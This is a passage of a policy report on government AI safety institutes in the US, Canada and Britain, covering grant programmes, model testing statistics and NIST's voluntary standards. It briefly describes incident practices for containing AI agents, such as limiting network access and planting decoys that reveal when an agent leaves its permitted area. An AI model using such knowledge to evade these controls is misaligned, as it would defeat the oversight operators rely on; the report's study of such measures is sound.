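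Legislation could make the centre harder to abolish. The House bill that would establish it in law also calls for a study of whether it should leave NIST. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing for danger. Moving it would not settle who decides what the centre may publish. If a law secured its existence and budget without requiring it to report publicly, officials could still order a halt like the one in June.

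The White House has meanwhile set up other channels to the developers. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, reports to him and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names four leaders, one of them the director of national intelligence and none from the Commerce Department. By 16 October the task force was telling developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

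Members of the task force met six companies on 3 December to discuss the voluntary safety accord the companies had signed in September. The companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* does not mention any role for the centre in the meeting or these commitments.

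Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, had already asked what purpose government testing would serve if companies had their own evaluators and auditors. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

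## Grants to outside researchers in Canada and Britain

University researchers and scientists at a government laboratory do most of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research. The institute's own office is part of the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), and handles policy and relations with other countries' institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute has run grant programmes alongside its testing since 2024, and it now leads a fund larger than Canada's main grant programme.

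### Canada's two research streams

The Canadian government set aside C$50 million over five years in its April 2024 budget and launched the institute that November. According to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), C$27 million of this goes to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that already ran the national AI research strategy. CIFAR uses the money to fund projects that researchers propose themselves. The remaining C$23 million funds the office in ISED and a separate stream of projects on official priorities, such as cyber-security, run by the National Research Council, the government's own research organisation.

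In *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*, Hemmadi (2024) reported that CIFAR's money would also help Canada's three national AI institutes hire staff scientists to work on safety. The institutes are Mila in Montréal, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

The agreement between ISED and CIFAR runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. In return for its funding, ISED expects new knowledge and skills, collaboration between universities and companies, research that policymakers can use, and trained specialists who stay in Canada. None of these expectations obliges anyone to test a particular model or answer an official's question by a set date. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's directors have said its work will generally be public and open source, and that each project will include efforts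 to reach people beyond the scientific community.

### Who chooses the topics and projects

CIFAR runs the grant competitions with guidance from a research council. Two professors direct the programme: Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a health law specialist at the Université de Montréal. The council's nine other members come mostly from the three AI institutes and the National Research Council. They meet every month by video call and receive a small honorarium, according to CIFAR. ISED also has some influence, because CIFAR agreed that its stream would support priorities the safety institute identified. Civil servants therefore probably have more say over topics than over individual awards.

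The programme drew on the International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to choose its first topics. The directors began with existing or emerging harms, such as deepfakes, misinformation, bias and threats to privacy, and at first put less weight on the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. They also ruled out research on AI's energy use, to reserve a limited budget for safety.

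Canada's AI safety field is so small that the same people have several roles. Bengio led the report that guided the first topics, founded Mila, which supplies members of the council, and won one of the first ten grants. Nothing suggests impropriety, and leaving him out of a Canadian programme would have been odd. But all ten winning teams in that round included someone from Mila, Amii or Vector. In the next round of the same competition, CIFAR's announcement shows such a link for only three of eight teams.

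### What CIFAR has funded

The first awards, in June 2025, were ten Catalyst grants of C$100,000 each. Each pays for one year of work and supports up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). CIFAR also gives up to C$700,000 each to Solution Networks, groups that work on one problem for two or three years.

| Awards | Announced | Projects | Value |
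|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst, first round | June 2025 | 10 | C$1 million |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | Up to C$1.4 million |
| Alignment Project, led by Britain | February 2026 | 4 | C$1 million |
| Catalyst, second round | March 2026 | 8 | Over C$1 million |
| Total | | 24 | About C$4.4 million |

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts the programme's 2025 funding at C$2.4 million. Ten Catalyst grants and two networks at the maximum of C$700,000 each add up to exactly that amount, so the figure is probably the total promised to those projects. CIFAR would then have paid out less than that in 2025, since the networks run for several years.

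The programme seems to have started slowly. If CIFAR spread its C$27 million evenly over the agreement's 4.4 years, it would spend about C$6.1 million a year, and the 2025 awards come to 39% of that. At that rate, it would have spent about C$8.6 million by the end of March 2026, but announced awards totalled C$4.4 million. CIFAR would then need to spend about C$7.5 million a year to use all the money by March 2029.

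These figures, calculated from published totals, probably overstate the shortfall. The awards don't include CIFAR's own costs or the staff scientists at the three institutes. Writing a new programme's rules and holding its first competition also takes time.

### What the grantees study

Matthew Taylor of Amii and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are building CIPHER, a tool to detect foreign interference in politics. It combines the judgement of human experts with an AI system that looks for coordinated disinformation. Once they have trained it, they plan to offer it to civil society groups around the world.

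In another Catalyst project, Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto is designing a safety system for "self-driving" chemistry laboratories, where software plans and carries out experiments. A device modelled on an aeroplane's black box records what happened, several AI agents monitor for danger, and a digital copy of the laboratory tracks conditions inside it.

The second Catalyst round went to the social sciences and humanities. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, describes a plan by two Toronto researchers to survey the same voters several times. They want to know whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change political attitudes more than a single one does. They will also separate the effect of familiarity from that of personalized messages. Another team, of economists and computer scientists, is working out how to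 certify AI systems for particular professional roles, such as those in healthcare or finance. The two Solution Networks study AI-generated evidence in the courts and AI models that serve speakers of some dialects badly.

So far, more has been published about the projects' aims than about their findings. Davidson's review of 2025 highlights a Vector Institute study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models, and Mila's AI Safety Studio, which develops safeguards for companion chatbots. Neither is among the ten Catalyst projects or the two networks, so the money for the institutes' own scientists may have funded them. The first Catalyst grants lasted until about June 2026, and academic papers often take months longer, so it is too early to judge the programme by its results.

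### Whether the Canadian institute tests models

The institute's mandate included testing from the start, but at the launch officials had not decided which risks to test for or whether to test models before release, according to Hemmadi. The National Research Council is the obvious place for such work because its scientists are government employees. Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* noted that the council's stream also covers projects with other countries' safety institutes.

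The stream had begun 13 projects, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. They include work on deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models. The note gives no findings from them.

The testing that ISED does report was joint work. The Canadian institute contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual evaluations led by Singapore and Britain, and in February 2025 it helped publish the test results at a summit in Paris. It also co-leads the international network's research on AI-generated content with Australia. In 2025 it signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models, to cooperate on safety research and testing.

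The Canadian AI Safety Institute's main web page announces the institute's first blog post on 8 July 2026. The post advises evaluators on what to publish about their tests. By then the British institute had been publishing reports on named frontier models for more than a year and a half. Canada's institute does some testing, mainly as a partner, but has no comparable record of its own.

#### The Tumbler Ridge request

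On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT in June 2025 because of worrying conversations but had not told the police, and the shooter had opened a second account. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March. Solomon then said he would ask the Canadian institute to examine the company's model and advise his office, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

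On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Karadeglija 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). Later that month he said it was still working with the company to get access, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. More than six weeks after the minister turned to the institute, its staff were apparently still waiting for the material he wanted them to assess.

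A testing body might not have done much better. The British institute also depends on developers' consent, and its staff specialise in what models can do. The question facing Solomon was largely when a company should report a user to the police, which involves privacy law and company procedure.

The British institute's existing security work with OpenAI would have helped with a minister's request for advice on a company's internal rules. CIFAR's grantees could not provide the same help. A professor with a one-year grant to make chemistry laboratories safer has no duty to drop that work to advise a minister, and the grant gives no right to see the company's rules.

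#### What the 2026 strategy changed

In June 2026, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* committed C$50 million to help the institute track new risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) also mentioned evaluations when he launched the strategy. The C$50 million equals the institute's original budget, but it is unclear how much will pay for people who run tests.

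The Canadian government continued to support outside research. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, put total commitments to Mila, Amii, Vector and the safety institute at more than C$200 million, so roughly three-quarters is for the three research institutes. The strategy also promises a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products. Funding outside researchers is still the safety institute's core function, but that could change if most of the new C$50 million goes to testing.

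A larger testing role would bring a new conflict of interest. The federal budget of November 2026 confirmed an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). If the institute tests Cohere's models under its memorandum, officials in the industry department will assess a company in which their government has a stake. Publishing the methods and results in full would help outsiders judge whether that stake had influenced the testing.

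### Britain's grants

The British institute opened its first grant competition in October 2024, offering up to £200,000 per project for research on systemic AI safety. This field studies how to protect the institutions and services that AI affects, such as hospitals or power networks, while most safety research focuses on the models. The institute invited applications from universities, companies and civil society, and announced 20 winners the following April, so the round cost at most £4 million.

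The institute has also paid outsiders for work that its own testers can use, whereas the systemic safety grants support a wider field. In November 2024 it offered bounties for new tests for dangerous capabilities and better software for running AI agents. It also funded Epoch AI, a research group, to interview AI researchers about how far AI could automate their jobs and how to test for this.

The Alignment Project is much larger. It funds research into making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. The British institute leads the coalition of governments, companies, research organisations and philanthropists that pays for the project. In February 2026 the coalition announced its first 60 projects and a total of £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project if all the money goes to those 60. At C$1.85 to the pound, the total is about C$50 million, as much as the Canadian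 institute's original budget.

Canada joined the coalition in July 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025), and CIFAR contributed C$1 million for four Canadian projects. Each project gets C$165,000 for a year and possibly a second year, along with computing resources and expert support (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs C$660,000, so the remaining C$340,000 would extend only two of the four.

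#### A worked example: measuring rare failures

In one of the Canadian projects, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta studies failures so rare that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal them. She will use statistical tools that other fields already apply to rare events (Amii, 2026).

A short calculation shows why ordinary tests are inadequate. Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. For small p, that means

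p > 3 ÷ n, approximately

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. At a rate of one in a million, a service with ten million conversations a day would still have about ten failures daily.

Importance sampling is a standard tool for such problems. Testers choose situations in which failure is more likely, then correct for how often those situations occur in ordinary use. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a risky type of request, and that the model fails in 1% of those. The overall failure rate from such requests is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. With 3,000 tests of risky requests, testers would expect to see about 30 failures, enough for a reasonable estimate. The method works only if testers know which requests are risky and how common those requests are. They would still miss failures in kinds of conversation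 that nobody thought to sample.

If research like this succeeds, government testers could use it on any model, even though it produces no finding about a particular one.

#### Why a testing body leads such a fund

Running a large research fund requires people who can tell a promising technical proposal from a weak one, and the British institute already employs such people for its tests. Its staff published a research agenda in May 2025, so they know which problems they want others to work on. They also have contacts at companies that might provide money or computing. Canada's experience fits this explanation, because CIFAR has chosen professors for many years but joined the British competition to fund its four alignment projects.

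Even with this fund, grants are not the British institute's core function. Several partners contribute to the £27 million, while the institute alone has £66 million to spend every year. The comparison with Canada shows that a well-funded body can support more outside research as a secondary activity than a smaller one can as its main work, so governments do not have to choose between testing and grants unless money is short.

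It is too early to conclude that testing makes a body better at giving grants. The first Alignment Project teams received their awards only in 2026, so nobody can yet compare their results with those of CIFAR's own competitions. Letting the main government tester become a major funder of the field also carries a risk, because researchers who hope for its next grant may be slower to criticise its tests.

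### What grants build

Training researchers is the clearest benefit of these grants. The first Catalyst round could support up to 20 postdoctoral researchers, and more than 55 experts had taken part in CIFAR's programme by January 2026. But the grants are small. A C$100,000 grant split between two postdoctoral researchers would give each C$50,000 and leave nothing for computing or travel, so many teams probably hired only one or added money from elsewhere. A year is also a short time to train someone, and Canada gains little if they then join a company abroad.

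Open competitions also attract researchers concerned about other risks. A testing team hires specialists for risks it already knows about, usually cyber-attacks and weapons. CIFAR's grantees include a team from universities and First Nations organisations designing a way for Indigenous communities to govern AI and their own data. Another grantee, a psychologist, is studying whether an AI system that seems caring can lead patients to trust bad medical advice. A government laboratory would probably not have started with either subject. The disadvantage is that 24 projects on almost as many subjects may never produce enough work on any one of them to reach an answer.

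University researchers can also publish without asking a minister. Canadian ministers would find it much harder to silence professors at a dozen universities than it reportedly was for American officials to halt the American centre's public reports. The Canadian government's influence over the programme comes from its funding, since CIFAR's agreement ends in March 2029 and the government could decline to renew it.

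Academics can have commercial interests as well. Jeff Clune, a professor whose CIFAR research post was renewed in May 2026, had recently co-founded a company that is trying to build self-improving AI. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors* that investors valued the company at US$4 billion.

Régis described Canada's research strength as a form of soft power, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. She made the point in June 2025, when many governments were shifting their focus from AI safety to wider use of AI. Research can help a country influence international discussions even if it has no frontier test results, but that depends on the quality of the research.

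### Slow results and no secret work

Applications for the first Catalyst grants closed on 27 February 2025. CIFAR announced the winners 14 weeks later, and the projects then ran for a year, so the earliest would have finished about 15 months after the deadline. Britain did not award grants any faster. The systemic safety competition took five and a half months from the call to the winners, and about seven months passed between Canada's entry into the Alignment Project and the first awards. By contrast, the British and American testers published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release.

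Findings about a particular model can be out of date before an academic paper appears, so grants suit questions that will still matter several models later, such as how to measure rare failures or how courts should treat AI-generated evidence.

Grants also work well for research that needs no classified information. A programme that expects open publication is poorly suited to detailed work on biological weapons, for example. Canada's arrangement allows for this by giving national security projects to the National Research Council.

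### Professors, computing and access to models

A C$100,000 grant buys a lot of research in Canada because other programmes already pay for the researchers who receive it. Since 2017 the federal government has funded research posts called Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which help universities and AI institutes pay for professors and their laboratories. By May 2026 the programme supported 143 researchers and had allocated all of its C$162.2 million, six times the sum CIFAR received for safety. Every team in the first Catalyst round included at least one chair holder. A safety grant may pay for a postdoctoral researcher and some equipment, while the supervising professor costs the safety programme little or nothing.

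A country without such a base of professors could not expect the same return from small grants, because it would first have to attract professors, which takes years and costs far more. Canada's base also depends on renewed funding. In 2025 CIFAR and the three AI institutes asked for another C$186 million to extend the chairs programme to 2036, warning that Canada would soon have no way to recruit more AI researchers.

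Computing is scarcer than professors. The Canadian federal government committed C$2 billion to computing in 2024, but Papernot told Lowey that this "is really just keeping us afloat", with just enough for academic research to remain possible. A C$100,000 grant, worth about US$72,000 at C$1.39 to the US dollar, would cover little frontier testing. At US$1 per million tokens, it would pay for running the British institute's set of short cyber tasks, with its limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, on about four models, leaving nothing for salaries. The computing that comes with the Alignment Project grants may therefore be worth as much to a team as the larger cash award.

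Papernot has suggested research that would make testing cheaper for the public. With suitable cryptography, a developer could do the costly work of testing and monitoring its own system for a particular property, and outsiders could verify the result. Regulators and academics would need less computing of their own. Someone would still have to decide which properties matter, and the developer would have to agree to use such methods.

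Most academics can use closed models only as customers do, so they need open-weight models for deeper study. Open-weight models are enough for much of the work CIFAR funds. Gauthier Gidel of Mila, for example, is developing an automatic way to find weaknesses in language models, and he can test it on an open-weight model before trying it on closed ones.

Grant funding alone is not enough to study unreleased models or versions without safeguards. Developers already hesitate to share these with some governments, so they are unlikely to share them with dozens of university groups. A government institute could negotiate access for a few grantees or run their experiments for them, but it would need its own technical staff to do either.

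### Would a central team do more with the money?

The argument for a central team starts with how thinly Canada spreads its grants across 24 projects. Each has its own staff and subject, and most have secure funding for only a year. CIFAR can spend C$6.1 million a year, which would support a single team of about 20 researchers if each cost C$300,000 a year, including computing and overheads. They could share tools, hold security clearances, build lasting relationships with developers and answer a minister's urgent request. Once their tests worked, they could repeat them on every important new model.

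Supporters of grants can reply that such a team would be too small to test frontier models well. At the British institute's total budget per technical employee, C$6.1 million would pay for only about five. The team would have to compete with AI companies for recruits, and few leading professors would leave a university to join it. Much of its work might repeat British or American tests, and developers would have little reason to give a third government the same access. Grants let Canada use the professors it already has and study subjects the larger institutes neglect.

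This reply is a convincing argument against spending the whole sum on a small copy of the British institute, but it does not show that Canada can do without a central team. A dozen technical staff could check other governments' findings, arrange access for grantees and advise ministers in a case like Tumbler Ridge, even if they rarely ran large tests. The new C$50 million could pay for them without cutting grants. Canada could also make fewer, longer awards, since a one-year grant leaves a team little time to build on its first results.

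Canada is investing C$150 million in LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Bengio founded in Montréal to develop safer AI systems, and Germany is investing €100 million. Canada's share is more than five times what CIFAR received for its whole safety programme. LawZero will be able to pursue one line of research for years, which no Catalyst team can do. But it is not part of the government, so ministers will have no more power to assign its researchers to an urgent case than they have to assign university professors.

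## How NIST turns measurement research into voluntary standards

NIST publishes methods for measuring and managing AI, but it cannot require companies to use them. Like Canada's grant-holders, its scientists mostly study problems that will outlast any one model. They then write instructions, which NIST tries to persuade companies, government buyers and standards committees to adopt.

NIST distinguishes guidelines, which it can publish on its own authority, from standards in the strict sense, which require consensus among interested parties and approval by a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). American government agencies take part in standards-setting as one group among many, according to NIST's March 2026 slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*. NIST can therefore propose the text of a standard, but a committee it does not control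 decides the final wording.

### Two groups within NIST

The American centre tests models, arranges access with developers and writes advice based on that experience. NIST's older Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) studies how to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy, writes general guidance and takes part in standards committees. The two groups often work together, and staff from both have co-written some of NIST's technical reports.

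Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research in fiscal 2026, including $10 million to expand the centre. That would leave about $45 million for the agency's other AI research, though the figures MeriTalk reported do not show ITL's share. If core functions are judged by funding, NIST's core function in AI is measurement research and standards, even though the centre is mainly a testing body.

NIST also tests models in some of this research, but it does so to find better ways to test. In a pilot called ARIA, ITL combines specialists' ratings with feedback from human testers to study how language models perform in varied real-world conditions, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In July 2026 NIST also started a programme that evaluates models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark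 Performance* describes the programme's purpose as standardised, independent evaluation.

### From a research result to a standard

NIST announced a pilot project in March 2025 to move AI research into formal standards faster. Its staff write "zero drafts" on subjects that already have a body of scientific work behind them. NIST describes a process with these steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks companies, researchers and others which to take first.
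2. It publishes an outline for each topic it selects and collects comments.
3. It writes a full draft, collects more comments and revises the text.
4. It submits the result to a standards organisation as a proposal.
5. If the organisation takes up the proposal, its members negotiate the final standard and will probably change the draft.

The draft that has gone furthest covers public documentation for AI models and datasets. NIST published an outline in September 2025 and took comments until 17 October (NIST, 2025). The full draft followed in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September. It contains templates for describing models and datasets consistently, which could help organisations that cannot afford to develop their own, according to *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards work.

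The pilot's other draft is on testing and evaluation. NIST asked for comments on its outline by 12 September 2025, and the project page still listed only an outline in late July 2026. Neither draft had reached a standards organisation by then.

Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a committee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. NIST staff contribute to more than a dozen projects there, on subjects such as terminology, software quality and red teaming. They also edit a planned common format for reporting AI incidents.

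Guidelines have a shorter process because NIST can finish them itself. The centre released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026 and allowed 60 days for comments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the advice into choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The centre drew partly on its own tests of frontier models, so in this case its testing contributed to its standards work.

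In November the centre released a draft on human uplift studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sets a comment deadline of 22 February, 90 days after publication. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

### A worked example: what an accuracy score measures

NIST's February 2026 report, AI 800-3, shows what the research stage produces. NIST released it as a finished publication, apparently without a public draft, and invited questions by email. It addresses the basic question of what a model's score of 70% correct on a benchmark describes.

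*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included. The best estimate of both is often the same number, but the uncertainty around it differs.

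Suppose a tester gives a model 100 chemistry questions. The model always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 20, so it scores 70% on average. If the tester repeats the same test, only the 20 uncertain questions can change the score. The score could move much further on 100 new questions of the same kind, because the mix of easy and hard ones can change as well.

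To put numbers on this, let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly. Two averages matter:

- **W**, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), measures how inconsistent the model is on the same question. Here it is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.
- **B**, the variance of pᵢ, measures how much the questions differ from one another. Here it is 0.65 − 0.70² = 0.16.

With n questions and K attempts at each, the standard errors are

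benchmark accuracy: √(W ÷ nK)

generalized accuracy: √((B + W ÷ K) ÷ n)

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

| Test | Total attempts | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 attempt each | 100 | 70% ± 4.4 points | 70% ± 9.0 points |
| 100 questions, 10 attempts each | 1,000 | 70% ± 1.4 points | 70% ± 8.0 points |
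| 1,000 questions, 1 attempt each | 1,000 | 70% ± 1.4 points | 70% ± 2.8 points |

Repeating the same questions ten times makes the benchmark score much more precise but barely improves the estimate for other questions. Using the same 1,000 attempts on new questions improves that estimate far more. The tester needs at least two attempts at some questions to calculate the narrower margin, because a single attempt cannot show whether the model answers a question inconsistently.

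The choice can change whether one model looks clearly better than another. Say a second model scores 74% with the same margins. After ten attempts at each of the 100 questions, the first model's benchmark interval runs from 68.6% to 71.4% and the second's from 72.6% to 75.4%, so the second model is clearly better on these questions. But the intervals for generalized accuracy overlap, running from 62% to 78% and from 66% to 82%, so the second model may not be better at chemistry questions in general. (A proper comparison would look at the difference on each question, since both models took the same test.) NIST's *New Report* notes that the same thing happened with some pairs of real models on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond.

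Many testers calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This is valid for generalized accuracy, but it overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy because it includes differences between questions that would stay the same if the test were repeated.

#### Estimating how hard the questions are

Keller and colleagues also recommend a technique from other sciences, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it relates ability to difficulty in the same way as the centre's comparison of DeepSeek with American models. The analyst also assumes that the questions' difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data.

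The researchers tried the technique on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, usually with narrower intervals. It also revealed patterns that can't be seen in an average. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

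Two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, show why it is useful to separate B from W. The models averaged about 83% on both. On word problems about simple tables, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, scores differed less between questions, but the models changed their answers more often from one attempt to the next. A tester who wanted a better estimate would gain more from new questions on the table task and from repeated attempts on the logic task.

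The narrower intervals depend on the bell-curve assumption. The model in the chemistry example would fit that assumption badly, because it has no chance of answering 20 questions correctly and is certain to answer 60 correctly. The formula cannot produce a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. NIST acknowledges that the technique needs more assumptions but says it also gives analysts some ways to check them.

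No formula can correct for an unrepresentative benchmark. Generalized accuracy measures how a model performs on questions like those in the test, and benchmark writers often pick questions because models tend to get them wrong. A precise estimate of accuracy on exam questions is little help to a hospital that wants to know how a model will answer its patients. Similarly, the British institute's results on a single simulated network, "The Last Ones", don't show how a model would perform on networks unlike it.

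The British institute had already addressed part of this in its cyber tests by resampling both tasks and runs. NIST adds a request that every evaluator state which quantity a score estimates and which assumptions the interval depends on. A buyer could put that request into a contract without knowing any statistics.

### The risk framework and other guidance

NIST's best-known AI publication is the AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023. It gives organisations a voluntary way to govern AI and to identify, measure and deal with its risks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In a March 2026 update for its outside advisers, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work. At the end of September, NIST's main AI page still listed the framework,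 along with a concept note for a version on critical infrastructure.

Tests before release cannot show everything that happens once people use a system. AI 800-4, which CAISI published under the centre's old name in March 2026, covers monitoring after deployment. Staff held workshops with practitioners and reviewed the research literature to find out how organisations monitor systems now and what makes it difficult. The report describes problems more than it gives instructions.

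The centre launched a standards initiative for AI agents in early 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on security and identity. The centre asked the public about agent security and received about 400 submissions. ITL consulted separately on how to establish an agent's identity and permissions. Companies and open-source groups already write some agent protocols outside the formal standards organisations, so NIST has to work with them as well as ISO.

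The ten incident practices that NIST and two security agencies issued in October 2026 are more specific. The three agencies advise operators to give agents access only to approved network addresses and to plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also advise that senior leaders accept the level of risk before a training run or evaluation starts. These measures address failures like the British institute's incident that July.

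### A consortium that is hard to follow

NIST gets much of its outside advice from a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. The consortium began in 2024 as the AI Safety Consortium, with about 200 members, and had about 280 when NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. Members work under cooperative research agreements, a type that can give the centre access to private benchmarks and company data.

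At the renaming, NIST divided the work among six task groups. According to FedScoop, the groups cover testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, evaluation science, the bias and limitations of generative tools, documentation cards, and chemical and biological security. NIST invited new organisations with relevant technical skills to join on a first-come, first-served basis, and asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

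FedScoop complained about the lack of public records, which left outsiders unable to tell how much the consortium's members had done or whose advice NIST had taken. NIST did credit members of the consortium's Task Group 8 with feedback on the October incident practices, and the group's number suggests that NIST had added groups since May. But the credit does not show which companies commented or what changed as a result.

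### How voluntary text gains force

The most direct route is government purchasing. In March 2026, the centre reached an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) on evaluating models for USAi, an AI platform for federal staff. According to GSA, the centre will provide tools, help the agency choose and interpret benchmarks, and support tests in real government work. The two agencies will also write guidelines and checklists for the rest of the government.

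A voluntary checklist becomes binding on companies that want a government contract when an agency requires every bidder to meet it. This has already happened with NIST's cyber-security guidance. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says contractors must implement SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, under federal purchasing rules and under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. It says NIST's 2026 draft on securing AI data centres could follow the same path. No federal contract is publicly known to require AI 800-2 or AI 800-3 yet.

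State laws can also refer to NIST's work. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects a company from liability if the company finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's 2024 risk profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, offered a similar defence based on NIST's main framework. The Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change what counts as good practice in Texas without a vote in the state legislature.

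The comment period is therefore important even though the standards are voluntary. A company that ignores a draft may find the final text in a contract or a court case a few years later, and Mondaq advises businesses to comment while they can.

Evidence of adoption is strongest for the Risk Management Framework. Formal standards cite it, and NIST has published "crosswalks" that match its parts to those of other frameworks. AI 800-2 is too new for much evidence, but in July 2026 the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), linked to the draft in its guide to automated evaluations. This is weak evidence of influence among specialists, because the American centre belongs to the network.

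Even a well-known framework may have little effect on what organisations do, because a company can cite it in a policy and change nothing else. In January 2026 NIST published a report on how to measure the impact of AI standards, so the agency is aware of the problem.

### Slow drafts, industry and unsettled science

NIST took about 16 months to go from announcing its zero drafts project to producing the first full draft, a documentation template. In that time, the length of cyber tasks that models can finish would have grown about tenfold, based on the British institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. ISO standards then usually take about three years from proposal to publication.

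NIST argues that a thorough draft with broad support will help the committees agree sooner. This is plausible, but the pilot has not yet shown that it works. Delay matters less for a good dataset description template, which may last for years, than for a list of difficult cyber tasks, which may be useless within months.

NIST can move much faster when it does not need a committee's consent. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the agency's general guide to computer security incidents from its publication in 2004 through revisions in 2012 and 2025. At the same workshop in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) outlined the problems that AI incidents raise. Five months later, NIST and its partners published the ten practices, which build on the 2025 guide. Staff could produce them quickly because the guide already covered the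 basics of incident response.

Industry influence is harder to judge. NIST needs companies' knowledge of their systems, but the companies that will have to follow a text also have the strongest reason to soften it and the most staff to send comments. Some of the planned guidance serves them directly. In March 2026 the centre was preparing advice to help developers prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a developer's model. This advice may also serve national security, so it does not prove that companies set the agenda.

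Comments on NIST's zero drafts become part of the public record, which lets outsiders check them against the drafts. Anyone can comment by email or organise a listening session, so a small charity does not have to join a standards committee to be heard. NIST has been less open with AI 800-2. It said it did not plan to publish the feedback, although the emails could be subject to public disclosure. Unless they are released, readers cannot compare what companies asked for with the final version.

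Political influence is easier to document. The White House ordered the removal of subjects from the Risk Management Framework. NIST also has a mission to promote American technology, and in its March slides it invites American organisations to "help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work" in standards committees. Delegates from other countries may reasonably ask whether an objection from NIST is scientific or commercial.

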